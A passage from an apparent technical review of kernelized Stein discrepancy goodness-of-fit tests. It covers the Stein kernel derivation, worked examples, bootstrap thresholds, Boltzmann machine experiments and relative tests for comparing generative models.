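Multiplying out the inner product gives the four terms of the Stein kernel:

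h_p(x, y) = s_p(x)·s_p(y) k(x, y) + s_p(x)·∇_y k(x, y) + s_p(y)·∇_x k(x, y) + Σ_i ∂²k(x, y)/∂x_i∂y_i.

The derivation assumes that E_q h_p(X, X) is finite, which allows the average to move inside the inner product in step 3. (Liu and colleagues use the name KSD for the squared quantity.)

The first term is large when nearby data points have scores pointing the same way. The other three contain derivatives of the kernel and correct for how the points are spread out. For a Gaussian kernel with length-scale ℓ the whole expression is

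h_p(x, y) = k(x, y) [s_p(x)·s_p(y) + (s_p(x) − s_p(y))·(x − y)/ℓ² + d/ℓ² − ‖x − y‖²/ℓ⁴].

To estimate KSD² from a sample, we compute the score once at each data point and then do simple arithmetic for each pair. The V-statistic is (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j h_p(x_i, x_j), and the U-statistic omits the terms with i = j, as for MMD. Statisticians already had a large-sample theory for such averages, and both 2016 papers used it to build tests.

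### Two samples of three points

Let the model be N(0, 1), so that s_p(x) = −x, and let k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). The Stein kernel becomes

h_p(x, y) = k(x, y) [xy + 1 − 2(x − y)²].

The sample {−1, 0, 1} is centred on the model's mean, and {1, 2, 3} is shifted two units to the right:

| Pair in {−1, 0, 1} | h_p | Pair in {1, 2, 3} | h_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 2, 2 | 5 |
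| 1, 1 | 2 | 3, 3 | 10 |
| −1, 0 | −0.607 | 1, 2 | 0.607 |
| 0, 1 | −0.607 | 2, 3 | 3.033 |
| −1, 1 | −1.083 | 1, 3 | −0.541 |

Each pair of different points counts twice, once in each order. For {−1, 0, 1} the V-statistic is (5 − 2 × 2.296)/9 = 0.045, and for {1, 2, 3} it is (17 + 2 × 3.098)/9 = 2.58. The U-statistics are −0.77 and 1.03. In the second sample every score points left, towards the mean of the model, so the products of scores are all positive and increase the sum. In the first sample the scores at −1 and 1 point in opposite directions, so their product is negative.

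The value 0.045 is low even for a correct model. When the data come from N(0, 1), h_p(X, X) = X² + 1 has mean 2, so the V-statistic from n points has mean 2/n, which is 0.67 for three points. The value is lower here because the sample {−1, 0, 1} is spread more evenly than random draws usually are. The U-statistic, which has mean zero under a correct model, is negative for the same reason.

Multiplying f(x) = exp(−x²/2) by 1,000 would leave the score at −x, and so would leave every value in the table unchanged.

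### Score differences

KSD has a second form, which cannot be computed from data but explains what it measures. If q has a density that satisfies the boundary condition, Stein's identity holds for q as well, and E_q (T_q g)(X) = 0. Subtracting this zero cancels the derivatives of g:

E_q (T_p g)(X) = E_q [(T_p g)(X) − (T_q g)(X)] = E_q [(s_p(X) − s_q(X))·g(X)].

Let δ(x) = s_p(x) − s_q(x) be the difference between the two scores. Maximising over the unit ball then gives

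KSD²(q, p) = E [δ(X)·δ(X′) k(X, X′)].

KSD² is thus a weighted average of the products of score differences at pairs of data points, with the kernel giving nearby pairs the most weight. The function g that attains the supremum is proportional to E_q [δ(X) k(X, t)], which is the score difference smoothed by the kernel and weighted by the density of the data.

This form makes some values easy to find. If the data come from N(μ, 1) and the model is N(0, 1), then δ(x) = −x + (x − μ) = −μ at every x. Hence KSD² = μ² E k(X, X′) = μ²/√3 for the kernel used above. MMD² with the same kernel levels off:

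| Shift μ | KSD² | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 58 | 1.15 |
| 30 | 520 | 1.15 |

KSD² keeps growing because it uses the model's score at the data points, and the score of a normal density grows with distance from the mean. The two columns have different scales, so the larger numbers alone do not mean that a KSD test has more power.

The unlimited growth also depends on the model. A Cauchy model, with density proportional to 1/(1 + x²), has the score −2x/(1 + x²), which tends to zero far from the centre. As μ moves away from the centre, KSD² for data from N(μ, 1) levels off at 1/(3√3), or about 0.19.

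### When zero means equal

Suppose KSD is zero, and write u(x) = q(x)δ(x). The second form of KSD² is then

∫∫ k(x, y) u(x)·u(y) dx dy = 0.

Liu and colleagues call a kernel integrally strictly positive definite if this double integral is positive for every nonzero u whose square has a finite integral. The Gaussian kernel has this property. With such a kernel, the double integral is zero only if u is zero, which means the two scores agree wherever q is positive. If q is positive everywhere, equal scores imply that p = q.

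The argument holds only under conditions on the distributions as well as the kernel. Liu and colleagues require the integral of ‖q(x)δ(x)‖² to be finite. Chwialkowski and colleagues use a slightly different class of kernels, which also includes the Gaussian. They require E_q ‖δ(X)‖² and E_q h_q(X, X) to be finite, where h_q is the Stein kernel built from the score of q.

Heavy-tailed data can violate these conditions. Liu and colleagues mention an anonymous reviewer's counterexample with Cauchy data and a Gaussian model. For the model N(0, 1), the score difference δ(x) is −x + 2x/(1 + x²), which grows like x, while the Cauchy density falls only like 1/x². So E_q ‖δ(X)‖² is infinite and the theorem of Chwialkowski and colleagues does not apply. Liu and colleagues present the example as a failure of their own condition, but that condition requires the integral of ‖q(x)δ(x)‖² to be finite, which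 it is here because the density is also squared.

KSD detects the difference in this case. For the kernel in the examples above, KSD² is about 0.17, the same as for normal data shifted by 0.54. In practice, though, a few extreme points can dominate the V-statistic estimate, because it contains the terms h_p(x_i, x_i) = x_i² + 1, whose mean under a Cauchy distribution is infinite.

The opposite error, a positive KSD for a perfect model, occurs when the boundary condition fails. For the exponential density above, E_p (T_p g)(Y) = −g(0). With a Gaussian kernel, the largest value of |g(0)| in the unit ball is √k(0, 0) = 1, so KSD² is 1 even when the data come from the model. When the data lie in a region with a boundary, Gorham and Mackey require g to have no component pointing out of the region at its boundary. In this example that means g(0) = 0, which restores the identity.

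Even when a KSD of zero guarantees that the sample distribution matches the model, a small KSD does not guarantee that the two are close. Some kernels give a KSD close to zero for samples that are far from the model, especially in the tails or when the model has separate modes.

### An MMD whose kernel depends on the model

The Stein kernel is an inner product, h_p(x, y) = ⟨ξ_p(x), ξ_p(y)⟩, so it is positive definite and has an MMD of its own:

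E h_p(X, X′) + E h_p(Y, Y′) − 2 E h_p(X, Y),

with X and X′ from q, and Y and Y′ from p. For any fixed x, the function h_p(x, ·) has the form T_p g, so its average under p is zero. The second and third terms vanish, and what remains is KSD².

Swapping the model and data distributions changes the kernel in KSD, because h_p depends on the model p, but not in an ordinary MMD. For two normal distributions with mean zero and variances 1 and 4, and the same Gaussian base kernel as before, KSD² is 0.33 when the model has variance 1 and 0.11 when it has variance 4. MMD² is 0.094 in both cases.

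The model's score also makes KSD depend on the units of measurement, because a score is a change in log density per unit of length. Converting both the data and the kernel's length-scale from metres to centimetres divides every score by 100 and KSD² by 10,000, but leaves MMD² unchanged. A test is unaffected, since its threshold shrinks in proportion, but a KSD value means little unless the reader knows both the units and the kernel.

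### Fisher divergence and score matching

The Fisher divergence also compares scores, but at single points instead of pairs:

F(q, p) = E_q ‖s_p(X) − s_q(X)‖².

It fits into the same framework. If G contains all suitable functions with E_q ‖g(X)‖² ≤ 1, the largest value of E_q [δ(X)·g(X)] is √F, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. This G includes rough functions that the unit ball of an RKHS excludes. Liu and colleagues prove that

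KSD² ≤ √(E k(X, X′)²) · F,

so for a bounded kernel KSD tends to zero whenever the Fisher divergence does. For the shifted normal data F is μ², the bound is 0.67μ² and KSD² is 0.58μ².

The Fisher divergence has no counterpart to the closed form in h_p. Expanding the square produces the cross term −2 E_q [s_p(X)·s_q(X)], and Stein's identity for q, applied with g = s_p, turns it into an average that does not involve s_q:

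F(q, p) = E_q [‖s_p(X)‖² + 2 Σ_i ∂s_{p,i}(X)/∂x_i] + E_q ‖s_q(X)‖².

Here s_{p,i} is the i-th component of s_p. We can estimate the first average from data without knowing Z. The second is much harder to estimate because it depends on the unknown density q.

The second average is the same for every model, so it can be ignored when choosing among them. Score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, trains an unnormalised model by minimising the first average over its parameters. For a normal model N(m, σ²), the quantity to minimise is the sample average of (x − m)²/σ⁴ − 2/σ². It is smallest when m is the sample mean and σ² is the sample variance (with divisor n), which are also the maximum likelihood estimates.

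The missing term is a serious problem when testing a single model. Under the model N(0, 1), the computable part is the average of x² − 2, which is −1.33 for the sample {−1, 0, 1} and 2.67 for {1, 2, 3}. The second sample fits worse, but comparing either number with zero doesn't show how good the fit is, because the value for a perfect fit depends on q. KSD² is zero for a perfect fit whatever the model, provided the boundary condition holds. It also needs only first derivatives of log f, while the score-matching formula needs second derivatives. Liu and colleagues point out in their monograph that second derivatives are almost always prohibitively hard to obtain for complex models, such as those that solve systems of physical equations.

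## The first kernel Stein tests and their experiments (2016)

The closed form lets KSD² be estimated by averaging h_p over pairs of data points, but the estimate is never exactly zero, even for a perfect model. To build a test, Liu et al. and Chwialkowski et al. had to work out how large the estimate gets by chance when the model is correct.

### How the estimate varies

Let a(x) = E_q h_p(x, X) be the average of the Stein kernel between a fixed point x and a random data point. The U-statistic U then splits into three parts:

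U = KSD² + (2/n) Σ_i (a(x_i) − KSD²) + R,

where the remainder R has a typical size of 1/n. If the model is wrong, the middle term dominates the error. It is an average of independent terms, so the central limit theorem gives

√n (U − KSD²) → N(0, 4 Var a(X)).

Liu and colleagues omit the factor of 4 that the standard theory of U-statistics requires in the variance. The variance cannot be zero here. By Stein's identity, the average of a under p is zero, so if a were constant, it would be zero everywhere. Its average under q, which is KSD², would then also be zero.

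If the model is right, Stein's identity makes a(x) zero at every x. The middle term vanishes, R is all that remains, and

nU → Σ_j c_j (Z_j² − 1),

with Z_j standard normal, as in the limit for MMD. For the V-statistic V the limit of nV is Σ_j c_j Z_j², a weighted sum of chi-square variables. As Liu and colleagues put it in their conference slides, the error shrinks like 1/√n under a wrong model and like 1/n under the right one.

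For the model N(0, 1) and a Gaussian kernel with length-scale 1, U has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.015 when computed from 100 points drawn from the model. With 100 points from N(0.5, 1), it has mean 0.14 and standard deviation 0.065. A test at the 5% level needs a threshold of about 0.03, so it would detect this shift in roughly 95% of samples. With 10,000 points, the standard deviations fall to 0.00015 and 0.0063. As the sample grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero while U converges to a positive value, so the power tends to one against any fixed wrong model for which KSD is positive.

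The threshold of 0.03 came from the known moments of a very simple model. In general the weights c_j are the solutions of

c_j φ_j(x) = E_p [h_p(x, Y) φ_j(Y)]

for nonzero functions φ_j, and this equation contains an average under the model, which is what KSD was meant to avoid. Even with the weights in hand, the quantiles of such a sum have no formula, except in special cases such as equal weights, where it reduces to an ordinary chi-square. The eigenvalues of the n × n matrix of values h_p(x_i, x_j)/n approximate the weights, but both groups preferred to simulate the null distribution by reweighting the data.

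### Thresholds from random weights

Liu and colleagues use a bootstrap with multinomial weights:

1. Compute h_p(x_i, x_j) for all pairs, and from these values the U-statistic U.
2. Draw n times with replacement from the numbers 1 to n, and let N_i be how often i comes up.
3. Compute U* = (1/n²) Σ_{i≠j} (N_i − 1)(N_j − 1) h_p(x_i, x_j).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times.
5. Reject the model if the share of values U* above U is less than α.

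(In the paper's version of step 3 the weights w_i have 1/n subtracted from them. That is correct only if w_i is the count divided by n.)

Chwialkowski and colleagues use the V-statistic and random signs, a method known as the wild bootstrap:

1. Compute h_p(x_i, x_j) for all pairs, and from these values the V-statistic V.
2. Set W_1 = 1. For each later t, let W_t = −W_{t−1} with probability a_n, and W_t = W_{t−1} otherwise. For independent data a_n = 0.5, so every sign is a coin toss.
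3. Compute B = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j W_i W_j h_p(x_i, x_j).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Reject the model if V exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the values B.

Both methods work for the same reason. Since h_p(x, y) = ⟨ξ_p(x), ξ_p(y)⟩, the statistic V is the squared length of the average of the vectors ξ_p(x_i), and B is the squared length of the same average with the signs of some vectors flipped. Under a correct model these vectors have mean zero, so flipping signs at random leaves the size of their average about the same. Under a wrong model they have a shared nonzero mean. This mean contributes to V, but the random signs cancel it in B, so B shrinks like 1/n.

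For the sample {1, 2, 3} and the model N(0, 1), V was 2.58. Coin-toss signs give four distinct patterns, for which B is 2.58, 2.55, 1.47 and 0.96. The observed value is the largest of the four, but a test at the 5% level cannot reject with only four equally likely values. The theorems behind both bootstraps guarantee the level only as n grows, whereas the permutation test for MMD keeps its level at any sample size.

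### Correlated samples

Draws from a Markov chain resemble their neighbours, so both the permutation test and coin-toss signs reject correct models too often. An average of positively correlated vectors varies more than an average of independent ones, because the covariances between neighbours add to its variance. Independent signs remove those covariances from B, which makes the threshold too low. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, had developed the random-sign method for kernel tests on time series such as audio recordings.

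A smaller flip probability a_n preserves the correlations between nearby samples, because the signs at times s and t have correlation (1 − 2a_n)^|s−t|. This correlation halves about every three steps when a_n = 0.1 and about every 17 when a_n = 0.02. The theory requires a_n to tend to zero as n grows, but more slowly than 1/n.

Chwialkowski and colleagues tested the model N(0, 1) on 1,400 correlated draws from Student's t distributions with 1, 5, 10 and infinite degrees of freedom (the last is the normal distribution). They repeated each case 100 times. With a_n = 0.5, the test often rejected the correct model. With a_n = 0.02, the p-values were well calibrated, but the test had little power even at five degrees of freedom, because strongly correlated draws carry little information. The best compromise was to keep every twentieth draw and set a_n = 0.1. In general, they advise thinning the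 chain until successive draws have a correlation below 0.5, then using a_n = 0.1/k for some k below 10, with at least 500 × k points and at least 100 per dimension.

A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published both 2016 papers, called the assumptions on the scores "very restrictive". The bootstrap theorem requires, among other things, that h_p change at a bounded rate. This fails even for a standard normal model with a Gaussian kernel, where the slope of h_p at x = y + 1 grows like y². For independent data, the theorem of Liu and colleagues has weaker conditions, mainly that h_p(X, X′)² has a finite average.

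### The linear-time estimate

Computing all pairs takes time proportional to n², and so does each bootstrap repetition. Liu and colleagues also proposed a cheaper estimate that uses each data point once:

L = (2/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n/2} h_p(x_{2i−1}, x_{2i}).

L is an average of n/2 independent terms, so it has a normal limit whether the model is right or wrong. The threshold comes from the terms' sample variance and a normal table, without a bootstrap.

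L is much less precise than U. In the Gaussian example with 100 points, L has a standard deviation of 0.149 under the correct model, ten times that of U. A test based on L would detect the shift of 0.5 in fewer than a third of samples, and L would need 9,900 points to match the precision that U has with 100. An intermediate option is to split the data into blocks, use all pairs within each block and average the results. This requires more computation than L but less than U, and its precision is also between the two.

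Liu and colleagues first compared the estimates on a one-dimensional problem where classical tests also work. The data were 100 draws from a mixture of five normal distributions with equal weights and standard deviation 1. In half of the 1,000 trials the model was the true mixture, and in the other half they added noise to the mixture's means, variances or weights. KSD with the U-statistic did at least as well as the chi-square test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps between the cumulative distribution functions. It also did about as well as MMD on 1,000 exact draws from the model. The linear-time version of KSD tended to do worst.

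### The restricted Boltzmann machine

For their main experiment Liu and colleagues chose a Gaussian-Bernoulli restricted Boltzmann machine, which has continuous visible units x and hidden units r that take the values −1 and 1. Its joint density is

p(x, r) = (1/Z) exp(½ xᵀB r + bᵀx + cᵀr − ½‖x‖²).

The matrix B connects the two layers, and the vectors b and c shift the units. The model's density for the data is the sum of p(x, r) over all hidden vectors r. Each hidden unit enters the exponent separately, so the sum factorises into hyperbolic cosines:

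p(x) ∝ exp(bᵀx − ½‖x‖²) Π_j 2 cosh(½(Bᵀx)_j + c_j).

Differentiating the logarithm gives the score,

s_p(x) = b − x + ½ B tanh(½ Bᵀx + c),

where tanh acts on each entry. (The paper prints the score without the two factors of ½, which would be correct if the first term in the joint density were xᵀB r.) Evaluating it takes two matrix multiplications.

The experiment had 50 visible units and a deliberately small number of hidden units, 10. Given the hidden units r, the visible units are normal with mean b + ½Br and identity covariance, so p(x) is a mixture of Gaussians, as *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2023) notes. Ten hidden units give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 components, few enough for a computer to list them all. This makes it possible to compute Z and the exact likelihood, and to draw exact samples, as a standard of comparison.

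In each of 1,000 trials, Liu and colleagues drew b and c from a standard normal distribution and set each entry of B to −1 or 1 at random. They then took n = 100 exact draws from this machine as the data. The model under test was the same machine with probability one half, and otherwise a copy with independent Gaussian noise added to every entry of B. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the centre of a typical component by about 1.1, spread over all 50 coordinates. They scored each method by its error rate, which counts both false rejections and missed differences, so guessing gives 0.5. All tests used a 5% level, and KSD used a Gaussian kernel whose length-scale was the median distance between data points.

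| Method | What it needs from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood ratio | Both exact densities, including that of the data | Lowest error rate |
| KSD, U-statistic | Score at the 100 data points | Second |
| MMD, 1,000 exact draws | Listing all 1,024 components | Almost as good as KSD |
| MMD, 100 exact draws | Listing all 1,024 components | Worse than KSD |
| KSD, linear-time | Score at the 100 data points | Much worse than KSD with all pairs |
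| MMD, 1,000 Gibbs draws | Markov chain with 1,000 burn-in steps | Fails |

The likelihood ratio test uses the true distribution of the data and chooses between only two given densities, so it serves as a benchmark rather than a practical alternative. Liu and colleagues also estimated the ratio by annealed importance sampling, which approximates Z by moving draws through a series of distributions from a simple one to the model. With 1,000 intermediate steps, the estimate separated right from wrong models reasonably well, though less well than KSD or MMD with 1,000 exact draws. They did not turn it into a test because its error is hard to determine.

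With Gibbs draws, MMD took similar values whether the model was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues say this happened because the draws did not represent the model. Their explanation is plausible because flipping one hidden unit moves the centre of a mixture component by √50, or about 7, while each component has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A Gibbs sampler, which redraws each layer given the other, rarely crosses such a gap.

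The benchmark therefore mainly shows the advantage of not needing samples from the model. With ten good samples per data point, MMD performed almost as well as KSD. The result also depends on the kind of error in the model. Noise in B moves the components, whereas *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* found that standard KSD tests failed when only the components' weights changed.

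Later papers usually used 40 hidden units, which gives about 10¹² components and rules out exact draws. *λ-PSD* (2026) reports that KSD with an inverse multi-quadric kernel and n = 1,000 rejected 98% of models with a noise variance of 0.02. In *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling* (2020), MMD performed worse than every Stein test as the machines grew. *Minimax Optimal Goodness-of-Fit Testing with Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2024) suggests that dependent or inexact Gibbs draws may explain the weak result of an MMD-type test.

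### A comparison that favours MMD

Chwialkowski and colleagues compared KSD with the test of Baringhaus and Henze, the MMD-type test for normality in which the kernel's average under the model has a closed form. The model was a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The data came from the same distribution, but with a uniform random number between 0 and 1 added to one coordinate, which raises that coordinate's mean by 0.5. The table gives the power of each test.

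| Test | n | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 15 | d = 20 | d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baringhaus-Henze | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| KSD | 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Baringhaus-Henze | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| KSD | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

At 25 dimensions and n = 1,000, the MMD-type test detects the difference in 62% of samples. KSD detects it in 5%, about the same as rejecting at random 5% of the time. The difference is large, since with 1,000 points the mean of the altered coordinate lies 15 standard errors from zero. Chwialkowski and colleagues conclude that an MMD-type test is the better choice in higher dimensions when the kernel average has a closed form.

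The size of the gap depends heavily on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel of length-scale 1, at d = 25 and n = 1,000, the altered data raise the mean MMD² estimate by 1.4 of its null standard deviations, but raise the mean KSD² estimate by only 0.26 of its own. The Stein kernel adds up products of scores over all 25 coordinates, and 24 of them contribute only noise. With a length-scale of 7, about the distance between two typical points, both figures rise to about 35, and either test would practically always reject. The tests in the table must have used a length-scale much shorter than 7, so the table doesn't show that KSD is generally weak in 25 dimensions. In the Boltzmann machine experiment, KSD worked in 50 dimensions with 100 points, helped by a length-scale matched to the data and by errors spread over all the coordinates.

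### Approximate Markov chains and fitted densities

Austerity MCMC is a sampler that uses only part of the data to decide whether to accept each move. A tolerance ε controls how often that decision may be wrong, and a larger ε reduces computation but biases the draws. Chwialkowski and colleagues ran the sampler on a posterior distribution with two modes, given 400 observations, for values of ε from 0.001 to 0.2. For each value they thinned the chains, kept 500 draws and computed 100 p-values. They used the p-values to judge how large ε can be before the draws differ detectably from the posterior.

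One regression experiment used a Gaussian process, a flexible model for curves, fitted to 361 measurements from a solar dataset and tested on the remaining 41. The KSD statistic was near the top of the bootstrap distribution, and a plot showed that the model's Gaussian noise was a poor fit. Over 100 random splits, the p-values averaged about 0.1 and did not differ significantly from those of Lloyd and Ghahramani's MMD method. KSD needed no simulated datasets, whereas the MMD method needed 10,000 for a stable p-value.

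The last experiment tested an unnormalised density estimate whose logarithm is a function in an RKHS. Chwialkowski and colleagues fitted it to N draws from a standard normal distribution and tested it on 500 fresh draws. The test rarely rejected the estimate even at N = 500, but the p-values became uniform, as they should be for a correct model, only at N = 5,000. They then fitted a faster approximation, built from m random features, to 50,000 draws. With m = 50 or more, the test rarely rejected it, but the p-values did not become uniform however many features they used. Chwialkowski and colleagues attribute this to a fitting method that smoothed the density too much, a fault that a single test would probably have missed.

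### Problems left open

The tests were limited to moderate samples because the computation grows quadratically with the number of points. For 10,000 points, the matrix of Stein kernel values has 100 million entries, and 1,000 bootstrap repetitions require about 100 billion multiplications. The linear-time estimate avoids this computation but loses most of the tests' power.

Neither group had a way to choose the kernel to increase the test's power. The median distance between data points is a convenient length-scale, but it depends only on the data, not on how the model might be wrong. It also doesn't prevent the test from losing power in high dimensions. If a single coordinate is shifted by μ, a Gaussian kernel with the median length-scale puts the average of the KSD² estimate about nμ²/√(2d) null standard deviations above zero. For n = 1,000 and μ = 0.5, that is 35 in 25 dimensions but only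 1.8 in 10,000 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 100 by 100 image.

The tests also assume that the analyst fixed the model before seeing the data. In practice, analysts usually estimate its parameters, often from the same sample. Fitting the mean of a normal model with variance 1 to {1, 2, 3} gives N(2, 1) and lowers V from 2.58 to 0.045. Neither bootstrap accounts for the fitting, so the threshold is too high and the test rejects too rarely. Fitting on separate data, as in the Gaussian process and density experiments, avoids that problem, but the fitted parameters are then slightly wrong, and the test will detect the error if its sample is large enough. Liu and colleagues left tests for a whole family of models to future work. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) tries one such test on a Boltzmann machine with 30 visible and six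 hidden units.

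## Testing which of two or more models fits better (2016 onwards)

A goodness-of-fit test is little help in choosing between two wrong models, because it rejects both when there is enough data and neither when there is too little. Comparing the two p-values doesn't solve the problem, since a p-value measures the evidence against a model rather than the size of its error, and with a large sample both p-values reach the smallest value the bootstrap can return. Even if the test rejects only one model, the difference between them may be due to chance. *Informative Features for Model Comparison* (Jitkrittum, Sangkloy and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison of several GANs in which an MMD test rejected every one.

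A relative test compares the models' discrepancies directly. For models p_1 and p_2 and a discrepancy D, its null hypothesis is

D(p_1, q) ≤ D(p_2, q).

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that p_2 is significantly closer to the data than p_1, although p_2 may still be a poor model. Failing to reject it is not evidence that p_1 is better, so an analyst with no prior favourite has to run the test in both directions.

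### The difference between two estimates

Let U_1 and U_2 be the U-statistic estimates of KSD² for the two models, computed from the same n data points. As in the test of a single model, the error of U_j for a wrong model is approximately twice the error of the sample average of a_j, where a_j(x) is the average of the model's Stein kernel between x and a random data point. Subtracting one estimate from the other therefore gives

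√n (U_1 − U_2 − Δ) → N(0, σ²), with Δ = KSD²(q, p_1) − KSD²(q, p_2)

and

σ² = 4 [Var a_1(X) + Var a_2(X) − 2 Cov(a_1(X), a_2(X))].

The null hypothesis is that Δ is at most zero. The test assumes Δ = 0, the case in which a false rejection is most likely, and rejects at the 5% level if U_1 − U_2 exceeds 1.645 σ̂/√n, where σ̂ is an estimate of σ from the data. Because the limiting distribution is normal, the test doesn't need the bootstrap that a test of a single model requires.

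The covariance matters a great deal when the models are similar. Suppose the data come from N(0, 1), the models are N(0.6, 1) and N(0.5, 1), and the kernel is Gaussian with length-scale 1. The two values of KSD² then differ by 0.064. A sample that happens to lie to the right of zero lowers both estimates, so their errors largely cancel in the difference. With 100 data points, the standard error of the difference is 0.013, and the test almost always finds the better model. Without the covariance term, the standard error would appear to be 0.099, and the test would almost never find the better model. Using separate halves of the data for the two models would be even worse, with a standard error of 0.14.

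If both models are correct, they have the same score and therefore the same Stein kernel, so U_1 − U_2 is exactly zero and σ² vanishes. If only one model is correct, its term drops out of σ², but the other model's term keeps σ² positive. When the test uses MMD, each model has its own draws, so the estimates for two correct models still differ. That difference shrinks like 1/n and its limiting distribution is not normal, which makes the threshold unreliable. The MMD threshold is also unreliable when both models are very nearly correct, unless the sample is large.

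In *Kernel Stein Tests for Multiple Model Comparison*, Lim, Yamada and colleagues (2019) derived the covariance of two KSD estimates and used it to build the first relative KSD test, following the design of an earlier test based on MMD. Their theorem leaves out the factor of 4 in σ², although their proof includes it.

### The relative MMD test

Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, compared two models through samples from each. They worked out the joint normal limit of the two MMD² estimates on the assumption that both models differ from the data distribution. The variance of the difference has the same form as for KSD, with extra terms for the randomness of the model draws. The p-value is

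Φ(−√n (MMD²_u(p_1) − MMD²_u(p_2))/σ̂),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (The printed formula omits √n.) In a simulation with Gaussian distributions, a version that split the data between the two models had less power.

Their main experiments compared variational autoencoders, which turn random latent values into images and provide only a lower bound on the likelihood. They trained a reference network with 400 hidden units and 20 latent variables on 25,000 images of handwritten digits, and compared it with five other architectures using 20,000 further images. In the test, the reference network fitted better than both alternatives with 200 hidden units and worse than the other three. These results agreed with the lower bound on separate test data in all five comparisons. They also agreed with the accuracy of a digit classifier trained on the networks'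 features in four comparisons, and in the fifth the accuracies were almost equal.

They also trained 48 generative moment matching networks, which learn by minimising MMD itself. The test favoured networks with fewer generator layers in 393 of 512 comparisons, and those with more nodes in 450 of 576. Both favoured groups also had a much higher average likelihood estimate on test images. Bounliphone and colleagues report that the test generally agrees with the likelihoods, but in their table it favoured fewer autoencoder layers in 324 comparisons and more layers in 231, while the average likelihood was slightly higher with more layers. The error bars on those likelihoods are wide enough that neither ranking is secure.

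### Where one model is better

One model may generate better 3s and another better 6s, and a single number hides this. Jitkrittum and colleagues built tests that compare the models at a few chosen points v_1, ..., v_J in the data space, called test locations. For models that can only generate samples, they measure the squared MMD witness function at these points:

UME²(p, q) = (1/J) Σ_j (μ_p(v_j) − μ_q(v_j))²,

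where μ_p and μ_q are the mean embeddings and UME stands for unnormalised mean embeddings. For models with a known score, they use the finite-set Stein discrepancy (FSSD):

FSSD²(q, p) = (1/(dJ)) Σ_j ‖g(v_j)‖², with g(v) = E_q [s_p(X) k(X, v) + ∇k(X, v)].

The gradient is with respect to X, and g is the unnormalised function that attains the supremum in KSD. Computing either statistic takes time proportional to nJ rather than n². The relative tests, Rel-UME and Rel-FSSD, take the difference between the two models' values and, as before, use a threshold from the normal distribution.

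An analyst can choose locations to suit a question, such as photographs of smiling faces to find out which model generates smiles better. Alternatively, a computer can use 20% of the data to choose locations that maximise the difference between the models divided by its standard deviation, keeping the rest for the test. These locations show where p_2 fits better only if the test then rejects. With different locations, the test can significantly favour p_2 in one region and p_1 in another.

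Jitkrittum and colleagues used this to follow the training of a GAN on handwritten digits. They compared the network after 15 and 17 passes through the data, using 40 real images of one digit at a time as locations. Over 200 repetitions, the later network was mostly better near 6s and mostly worse near 3s and 9s. For the other digits, the two versions did not differ on average.

UME and FSSD measure different kinds of error. Suppose that p_1 is a bell curve on the left, p_2 is the same curve on the right, and the data are an equal mixture of both. At the left peak, p_1 has too much probability and p_2 too little, by the same amount, so UME gives a tie there and everywhere else. If only 30% of the data belong to the left peak, p_2 has the smaller error at that peak, and UME favours it. FSSD compares the slopes of the log densities. It favours p_1 at the left peak and p_2 at the right peak,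 because those are the models whose slopes match the data density there.

They also compared the tests with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a score for image generators that compares the means and covariances of features from an image-recognition network. When the two models were the same (two samples from one GAN, or two samples of real photographs), p_1 had the higher FID, and so would be judged worse, in 53% and 70% of ten trials respectively, whereas Rel-UME at a level of 1% never rejected. When p_1 was a GAN trained on smiling faces, p_2 was one trained on faces without smiles and the data were real faces without smiles, Rel-UME found the better model in 57% of trials with ten locations and in all trials with 40. The relative MMD test also found it every time, but took about ten times as long.

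In another trial, the data were an equal mixture of smiling and non-smiling faces, and no test rejected. Jitkrittum and colleagues conclude from this that neither GAN was better. But their tests could only reject in favour of p_2, so they would also have failed to reject if p_1 had been clearly better, and the FID values did favour p_1.

### Where relative KSD had more power

Jitkrittum et al. and Lim et al. used restricted Boltzmann machines to compare tests with and without access to the score. They made two models, p_1 and p_2, by taking the machine that generated the data and changing one entry of the matrix B, which connects its visible and hidden units. They changed the entry by 0.3 in p_2 and by a varying amount ε in p_1, so p_2 is the better model when ε is greater than 0.3.

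In Jitkrittum and colleagues' experiment, Rel-FSSD already had high power at ε = 0.35 with 2,000 data points. Rel-UME and relative MMD, which represented each model by 2,000 draws, had low power. Lim and colleagues used 20 visible units, five hidden units and 1,000 data points. The power of relative KSD rose steeply once ε passed 0.3, while relative MMD needed a considerably larger gap.

Changing one entry of B by 0.05 changes the score by a small but exactly known amount at every data point. A sample from the model shows this change less clearly, because random variation between two sets of 2,000 draws can easily hide it. More draws would reduce this variation, but neither group tested MMD with many more draws than data points.

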